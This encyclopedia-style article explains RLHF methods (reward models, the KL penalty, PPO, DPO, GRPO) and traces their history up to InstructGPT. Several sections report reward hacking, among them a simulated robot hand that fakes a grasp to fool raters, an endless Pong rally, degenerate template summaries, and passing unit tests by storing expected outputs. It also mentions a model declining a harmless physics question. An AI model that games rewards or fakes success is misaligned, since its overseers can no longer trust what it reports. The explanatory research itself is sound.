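# Human-Feedback Training in Language Models and Other Generative AI

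## How human-feedback training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. Human raters look at two or more outputs for the same prompt and pick the best. A second model learns to predict their choices by giving each output a score. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, then adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots, video games and text summaries. It then became standard for chat assistants and has since spread to generators of images, video, sound and 3D objects.

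RLHF comes late in a model's training. A language model begins as a base model, which has only learned to reproduce patterns in a large body of data, usually by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A base model may answer a question or continue with more questions, since web pages contain both. The later training, meant to make the model useful and well behaved, is called post-training, and RLHF is one part of it. The broader term "human-feedback training" also includes methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate scoring model.

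### Judging what one cannot specify

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. In a board game the final result can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to define a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough approximation often scores well without doing what people want. The usual alternative is to demonstrate the task, but people cannot demonstrate some tasks, such as moving a body with many joints and a very non-human shape, though they can often recognise the right behaviour when they see it.

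In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. They noted that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, which have so few possible answers that judging one can be as hard as giving it. They argued that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to check than to produce. This is true only to the extent that the rater can spot a fluent explanation that is wrong.

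A language model could answer the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty" in different ways. In answer A, rain washes tiny amounts of salt out of rocks, rivers carry it to the sea, and the salt stays behind when the water evaporates. Answer B correctly explains the same thing in terms of sodium and chloride ions, chemical weathering and hydrothermal vents. Most people would quickly choose A, but very few could write a formula in advance that ranks every possible answer by how well it suits a ten-year-old.

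Raters usually compare outputs instead of grading them one at a time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores on an absolute scale, and that tests on synthetic tasks suggested comparisons carried almost as much information. But a comparison is only relative, and Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer may just be the less incorrect of two wrong ones.

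### Demonstrations, then a reward model

RLHF for language models usually has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this sequence to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have since changed the process a good deal, but the field still uses its terms.

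In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model imitates chosen example outputs. A labeler writes a good answer to the salt question, and training raises the probability of that text, token by token. Imitation has a weakness that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, spelled out: the training loss draws no distinction between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a trivial one, such as picking a different synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate the poor demonstrations along with the good. Suppose that after SFT the model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time. (A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible answers; two are enough to show the arithmetic.)

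For the second stage, developers sample answers from the SFT model and ask people which they prefer. Each choice is a preference comparison. The reward model that learns from them is commonly a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number. To connect that number with human choices, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests:

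$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compared the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the predicted preference for A is $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%.

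Training chooses the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the data. When a rater picks A, scores of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round the loss would be 1.31, and training would push them towards the right order.

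If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the reward gap that minimises the loss is almost exactly 1. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose A, not how much better A is. A slight advantage that every rater notices produces a larger gap than a big advantage that raters disagree about.

Only the difference between scores matters in the formula. Rewards of 102 and 101 would predict the same 73%. Because the formula sets no zero point, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. They also saved labour by having people rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula also predicts almost no mistakes when the gap between scores is large. Real raters have some constant chance of error whatever the gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

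### The reward and the leash

In the third stage the language model becomes a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that chooses outputs. Training tries to maximise the reward minus a cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model before reinforcement learning. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an output to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that are rare under the reference.

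Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages mode collapse, in which outputs narrow to a few similar kinds, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues, whose model continued stories in a given style, asked raters to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In some runs they adjusted $\beta$ to hold the divergence at a chosen value, because runs with the same $\beta$ could end up at quite different distances from the reference.

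The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took from earlier work and put to new use:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy's probability for each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.2 and answer B a probability of 0.8, and their rewards are 2 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, A gets a weight of $0.2 \times e^{4} \approx 10.9$ and B a weight of $0.8 \times e^{2} \approx 5.9$, so the policy should give A about 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, A's share exceeds 99.9%. With $\beta = 1$, it is only 40%, so B remains the more common answer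 even though raters like it less.

The objective balances average reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference. At $\beta = 0.5$, a policy identical to the reference has an average reward of 1.2 and no penalty. A policy that always gives A has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.80, so it also scores about 1.2. The policy that gives A 65% of the time scores higher, at 1.41.

In this formula, an output with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, so in this idealised form training only reweights what the reference model could already produce. The objective also contains nothing to preserve disagreement among raters. At $\beta = 0.1$, if raters split 73 to 27 between two answers, the trained model practically always gives the majority's answer.

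### PPO, DPO and GRPO

The exact solution is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. Developers approach it by other routes.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round of PPO, the current policy generates a batch of outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of outputs that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The difference between an output's score and the expected score is called the advantage, written $\hat{A}$. A separate network, the value function, estimates the expected score. For the salt question, this estimate would start at 1.2, the average reward under the SFT model, which gives A an advantage of $+0.8$ and B an advantage of $-0.2$.

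What distinguishes PPO is a limit on how much a single round can gain from changing the policy. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\rho_t$ compares the new and old probabilities of an action $a_t$ in a situation $s_t$. In a language model the action is the next token and the situation is the text so far. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a favoured action brings no further gain once its probability has risen by a fifth. If the whole of answer A were one action, that would mean a rise from 20% to 24% before the next batch. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any limit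 the average was $-0.39$, worse than random, because on one task the policy fell apart.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in language models, the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of an answer, while the KL penalty applies to each token. PPO also requires a lot of computation, because the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function all have to run during training while the policy keeps generating text.

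Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes most of this machinery. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution so that the reward stands alone on one side:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

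$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad u(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $u(y)$ is the reward that the policy's probabilities imply for an answer $y$. Training is then ordinary supervised learning on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. In the salt question, moving A from 20% to 65% and B from 80% to 35%, at $\beta = 0.5$, gives a difference of 1 inside the brackets, which matches the original gap between rewards of 2 and 1. The update also gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. These results are limited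 evidence about much larger models. Plain DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs and doesn't use new outputs from the policy as it changes.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the generation of fresh outputs and drops the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it for mathematical reasoning. The objection there to PPO was that the value function is typically about as large as the policy, and hard to train when only the last token gets a score. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

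$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The rest of the method resembles PPO, with the same clipping and a KL penalty placed directly in the loss. A group of one A and one B has a mean reward of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. A group of one A and four Bs, which is what the SFT model would produce on average, gives A an advantage of $+2$ and each B $-0.5$, so a good answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rarer in its group.

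*DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO, with 64 outputs per question, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the school-level problems of GSM8K. However, dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the scores when a group's rewards are nearly equal, because rewards of 1.01 and 1.00 produce the same $+1$ and $-1$ as rewards of 2 and 1. If all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from that group. Standard GRPO can also favour longer answers for reasons unrelated to their quality. *OR Else* (2026) credits a variant called Dr. GRPO with identifying and correcting this bias.

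All of these algorithms can also be used beyond text. Diffusion models, for example, turn random noise into an image, video or sound through many small denoising steps. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same formulas for these models by treating each denoising step as an action.

### Who or what supplies the judgment

PPO and GRPO need a score for each output, while DPO needs pairs of outputs with one marked as better. The algorithms work the same way wherever these scores and labels come from, and much of what changed in the field after 2022 was their source.

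With human feedback, a person compares two outputs and chooses one. With AI feedback, a model makes the choice instead. This is cheaper, and people influence the choices less directly, through the written instructions they give the judging model. Lambert notes that many new teams use AI feedback to avoid the cost of collecting human comparisons, and that nobody outside the companies building the latest models knows how much of the preference data comes from people and how much from AI.

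A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as a unit test for a program or a known answer to a sum. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) combines this form with GRPO. A program could verify that an explanation stays under 60 words, but no such check can establish that it suits a ten-year-old.

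Rubric rewards cover some of the cases in between. For the salt question, the rubric might be a list of criteria requiring the answer to say that rivers carry the salt, mention that evaporation leaves it behind, and avoid words a child would not know. An AI grader usually marks each criterion, and the marks add up to the reward. The reward therefore depends on both the rubric writer's judgment and the grader's. Unlike a bare preference, a rubric states a standard that people can inspect, but it omits any criteria its writer didn't think of.

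Companies also use implicit feedback, which they take from users' actions, such as accepting a suggestion or clicking an advertisement. These users were not asked to judge anything.

If a developer discloses only that it used DPO or GRPO, readers can't tell which of these sources it relied on, or whether any person judged the outputs. The GRPO runs in *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, while later work uses the same algorithm with automatic checks. A DPO dataset may consist of human choices or, as Lambert describes for mathematics, of correct answers paired with incorrect ones.

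### Why a learned reward is only a proxy

The reward model predicts the choices of particular raters on particular outputs, but developers want it to measure whether an answer is good for the person who asked. One reason the two differ is that a rater who did not write the prompt has to guess what its author wanted. Raters also take shortcuts, and Lambert lists a liking for length, certain formatting and agreement with the user's stated beliefs among the biases that can pass from preference data into the finished model.

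Raters also disagree. The labelers employed by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted those labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy. These figures are close to the limit set by human disagreement, but they measure accuracy on ordinary outputs, and reinforcement learning pushes the model toward unusual ones.

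Suppose the salt question has a third possible answer, C, a string of cheerful nonsense that the SFT model produces once in a thousand tries. No rater saw anything like it, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 5. A test on ordinary samples would barely show the mistake. Yet with $\beta = 0.5$, the exact solution gives C a weight of $0.001 \times e^{10} \approx 22$, and C becomes the answer about 57% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, its share is about 4%. A strong KL penalty limits the damage from such errors, but it also limits the improvements that training is meant to produce.

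This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward score without delivering what the reward's designers wanted to measure. It requires no intention from the model, since the optimisation follows the score. It also occurs with rewards that aren't learned. Leike and colleagues pointed to standard automatic measures of translation and image quality that yield degenerate results when a system optimises them directly. Besides the penalty, the main defence is to keep collecting comparisons on the policy's newest outputs, so that raters see answers like C and the reward model can learn to mark them down. Christiano and colleagues found that feedback gathered during training kept their system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. New comparisons don't correct errors that the raters themselves cannot see. Verifiable rewards avoid the raters' mistakes but can also be exploited. For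 example, a program can pass every unit test by storing the expected outputs for the inputs tested.

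## First uses in simulated control and text summaries, 2017–2020

RLHF in its modern form began with simulated robots and old video games. Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, used eight robot tasks in a physics simulator and seven Atari games. All of these came with a reward function, but the researchers withheld it from the learning system and even blacked out the score on the Atari screen. The system had to learn the goal from people's judgments, and the researchers then used the hidden rewards to measure how well it had done so.

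Earlier researchers had also trained systems on human feedback, mostly on much simpler tasks. The obstacle was that reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. Christiano and colleagues used a reward model in place of a human rater most of the time, so people had to judge only about 0.1% of the system's interactions, according to the conference version of their paper.

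### Judging clips of one or two seconds

Contractors read a description of the task, watched two short clips side by side and picked the one in which better things happened. They could also call a tie or say that they couldn't tell. A choice took 3 to 5 seconds on average. The reward model scored each moment of behaviour, and the Bradley–Terry formula compared the totals for the two clips, $c^1$ and $c^2$:

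$$P(c^1 \succ c^2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t)\Big)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the system observes at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action it takes. A single choice between clips does not show which moment mattered, but over hundreds of choices training can identify the moments that raters like. Comparing single frames avoids this ambiguity, but the system learned much less from each judgment.

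On the robot tasks, the system trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. The researchers also tested a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. With 1,400 of the program's comparisons, the system did slightly better than one trained directly on the true score, perhaps because the learned reward function also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success.

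The Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while a system that relied on the score had to pass one by luck first. In Q*bert, the system trained on human feedback never got beyond the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the rating for two of the robot tasks, so small differences in the results are weak evidence.

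The researchers also taught behaviours for which no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its staff spent two hours writing a reward function by hand for the same trick, and that the resulting flip was much less elegant. The evidence for this difference is a pair of videos rather than a measurement.

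### An endless rally and a false grasp

The first cases of reward hacking under human feedback come from the same project. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons from the automatic judge at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally forever. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explained that the reward model may overestimate the reward in situations that the system reaches after feedback stops. The reward model in the salt example overestimated answer C in a similar way.

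In the main experiments, by contrast, the system received comparisons throughout training, at a rate that fell as it stabilized. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up that added human demonstrations, reports persistent reward hacking only in runs where the feedback had been frozen.

New feedback did not correct a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Raters approved of what they saw, and the reward model accurately reflected their approval. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that raters could judge depth. It described the case as an illustration and did not report how often such failures occurred.

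Researchers still use preference learning for robots, as in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), but the method's next developments were in text.

### From games to GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues moved the method to language because people express complicated wishes in words, and games involve little of that. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. The Atari systems had started from random behaviour, but GPT-2 could already write fluent English, and training could damage that ability. The KL penalty was meant to prevent this. In a trial without the penalty, where the reward was an automatic measure of positive sentiment, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, credits the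 2019 work with formalising much of the vocabulary the field still uses.

Two of the four tasks were about style. The model continued a passage of fiction by a sentence or so, and raters picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. After training on 5,000 such choices, raters preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear gain. Raters also preferred the model trained on human judgments 77% of the time over one trained with a classifier of product reviews in place of those judgments.

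The other two tasks were to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion site whose users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). After training on 60,000 choices per task, the model produced summaries that beat the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% of the time on news.

These figures overstated how well the model summarized, because it had learned to copy. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the source on Reddit and 98% on news, though it varied which ones it took and skipped greetings and other preamble. On both tasks, raters preferred summaries made by copying the first three sentences of the source to the model's.

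The raters' instructions partly explain this, because they said to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries. But the researchers thought the human summaries were better, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that hurried raters had adopted the rule of picking whichever summary copied. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices and with the raters on fewer than half. As with the grasping hand, the reward model had learned the raters' choices, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

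Continuous labelling made the problem harder to catch. Ziegler and colleagues had kept the approach that worked in Atari, in which people judged the newest outputs during training. This seemed to help with summaries. The model trained this way beat one trained only on judgments of the original model's outputs in about 65% of comparisons, although results varied a lot between runs. It made no difference on the style tasks. Labels had to come back within about half an hour, which left little time to check them. By the time anyone identified a careless rater, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's choices. A fault in any part of the system could also ruin the whole run.

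A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training on the happiness task favored the text raters liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model learned to produce low-rated text in natural English. Because the instructions had told raters to mark sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They later suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line. The failure was a programming error rather than reward hacking, since the model was correctly optimizing the reversed reward. It also showed that the KL penalty could keep text fluent without making it text that people wanted.

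### Batches, and time spent with raters

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 study, changed most of the methods that had caused problems in it. They collected comparisons in large batches. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far, trained a new policy and sampled summaries from it for the next batch. Raters still saw recent outputs, including more than 8,000 pairs in which both summaries came from the same reinforcement-trained policy, but the researchers now had time to check the labels between batches.

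According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors as raters and paid them by the hour regardless of output, so they had no financial reason to rush. New raters went through paid training, and the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and held video calls about disagreements. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries of it, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities. In one check, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing between two summaries would give 50% agreement, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019.

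The main dataset held 123,169 Reddit posts, about two thirds of them on relationships, and raters made 64,832 comparisons between summaries. The models had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters and first learned to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. After the models were trained on feedback, raters preferred the smaller one's summaries to the users' own 61% of the time, and the larger one's about 70% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model about ten times the size of the smaller one, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time.

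Length explains some of the 70% preference for the model's summaries over the human ones. Raters liked longer summaries, and the models drifted towards the maximum length allowed. After a correction for length, the figure fell to about 65%. The human summaries were also a modest standard, since they were whatever Reddit users had typed under their own posts. The comparison with imitation is not quite fair either, because it would have been too expensive for raters to spend as much time writing good examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning on the larger model alone took about 320 GPU-days.

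The copying mostly went away. The larger model's summaries shared 46% of their word pairs with the source post, compared with 49% for a model of the same size trained by imitation. For the smaller model, copying rose from 49% to 53%. Better labels may explain the overall improvement, but the researchers had also switched to larger models, started reinforcement learning from a model that already wrote summaries, and stopped training on news, where copying works best. The study did not separate the effects of these changes.

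The researchers instead used news to test transfer. Without any training on news summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model scored 5.25 out of 7 with raters. The model that had only imitated Reddit summaries scored 4.41, and the human-written news summaries, which were nearly twice as long as the feedback model's, scored 5.54. Copying the first three sentences of the article scored highest, at 6.23. This time the researchers investigated and found that raters had strongly preferred the copied sentences to the human summary in 20 of 143 comparisons. In most of those, the human summary had left out a key point or added information that wasn't in the article. The human-written summaries were probably highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. The raters of 2019 may therefore have had better reasons for choosing copied news sentences than the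 researchers had assumed.

The central result has held up in at least one outside replication. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the process from scratch with open models and found that quality again rose with model size. However, they used GPT-3.5 rather than people to judge quality.

All three projects were research demonstrations. OpenAI released code from the two text studies, along with comparison data, but neither was a product.

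### When more optimisation made summaries worse

Stiennon and colleagues also deliberately tested what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model, a problem earlier work had run into by accident. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved at first. With further optimisation, the reward model predicted still better summaries but people liked them less, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference. Later researchers measured how this over-optimisation grows.

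The model optimized most heavily against the reward model summarized a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by question marks, swearing and "pls". For other posts, it produced nearly the same sentence with a landlord or a roommate in it. The summaries still gave a rough idea of each post, but they followed a single template.

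The template may stem from the data. Many of the Reddit posts ask for advice, and a good summary of such a post often ends with the question. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people only tell embarrassing stories, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time, while the larger model did so only about a quarter of the time. Such errors do little harm on ordinary summaries, and the same reward models were good at detecting summaries that swapped the people in a story. But strong optimisation could plausibly turn a slight bias towards pleas for help into "pls halp" at the end of every summary.

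ROUGE, the older and standard automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. The researchers generated many summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest, using either ROUGE or a learned reward model. As the number of candidates grew, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model.

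## Chat assistants become the main use, 2021–2023

The summarising models of 2020 did only one task, but OpenAI's customers wanted help with many. They were sending their requests to GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 only continued text, so its replies often didn't do what customers asked. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments, while their own model, InstructGPT, began the story.

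With InstructGPT, OpenAI also put its alignment research into a product for the first time. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default language models on its API, which other companies' programs use to query its models. A footnote adds that the deployed versions were trained on the same human data with a slightly different method, so the published experiments describe models similar but not identical to the deployed ones.

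### The people and data behind InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgments. Nineteen contractors later answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

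Most prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI notified customers that it might train on what they typed. Over 96% of the data was in English. Requests to generate text, such as stories and advertisements, made up 46% of the customer prompts in the reward model's data, and chat made up only 8%.

Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations. The contractors had written most of these prompts, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. The reward model learned from rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels.

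OpenAI's main contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. A separate group, which OpenAI hired only for evaluation and did not screen, agreed 77% of the time. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison, so the training data rarely showed where people would have disagreed.

For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% as much computation as the original training of GPT-3. Fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day) and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

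### What the raters preferred

Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Supervised fine-tuning produced part of the gain, and reinforcement learning added more.

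The test prompts came from customers already using early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results barely changed on prompts written for GPT-3. The unscreened raters also had much the same preferences. Academic instruction datasets were a poor substitute for customer data. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 models fine-tuned on two of these datasets, FLAN and T0, nearly 80% of the time. Both favour tasks with answers that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

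InstructGPT was also more truthful on most measures. In tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the source, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave true and informative answers about twice as often. The 1.3-billion-parameter model, which people preferred to the full GPT-3, was an exception. It gave true answers to 29.7% of the questions, compared with 31.2% for a GPT-3 model of the same size.

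The results on toxicity depended on the instructions. On an automatically scored scale from 0 to 1, the largest InstructGPT model averaged 0.20 when told to be respectful and GPT-3 averaged 0.23. Without such an instruction, both scored 0.23. When told to be biased and offensive, InstructGPT scored 0.40 and GPT-3 0.29. InstructGPT had become better at following even bad instructions, which fits the way OpenAI collected the data. Raters put helpfulness first when labelling for training, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

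Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from its training data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because few training prompts had contained a false premise. The model also declined to predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, perhaps because the instructions had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

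### Losses on standard tests

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered the model's scores on several standard language tasks, a decline that researchers call an alignment tax. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a KL penalty 100 times the usual size did not restore the scores, and it reduced the reward considerably.

Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training worked better. Alongside each batch of reinforcement learning, the model also practised predicting ordinary text from the data used to train GPT-3:

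$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the usual reward with its KL penalty. In the second, $z$ is a passage from the original training data $D_{\mathrm{pre}}$, and $\gamma$ sets that part's weight. Raters liked the resulting model about as much as the one without the extra term. The table gives the largest models' scores, and higher scores are better.

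| Test | Examples in the prompt? | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

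The remedy recovered most of the losses but did little to restore the DROP score when the prompt contained no examples. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already cut that score to 15.8, so most of the loss came before reinforcement learning began.

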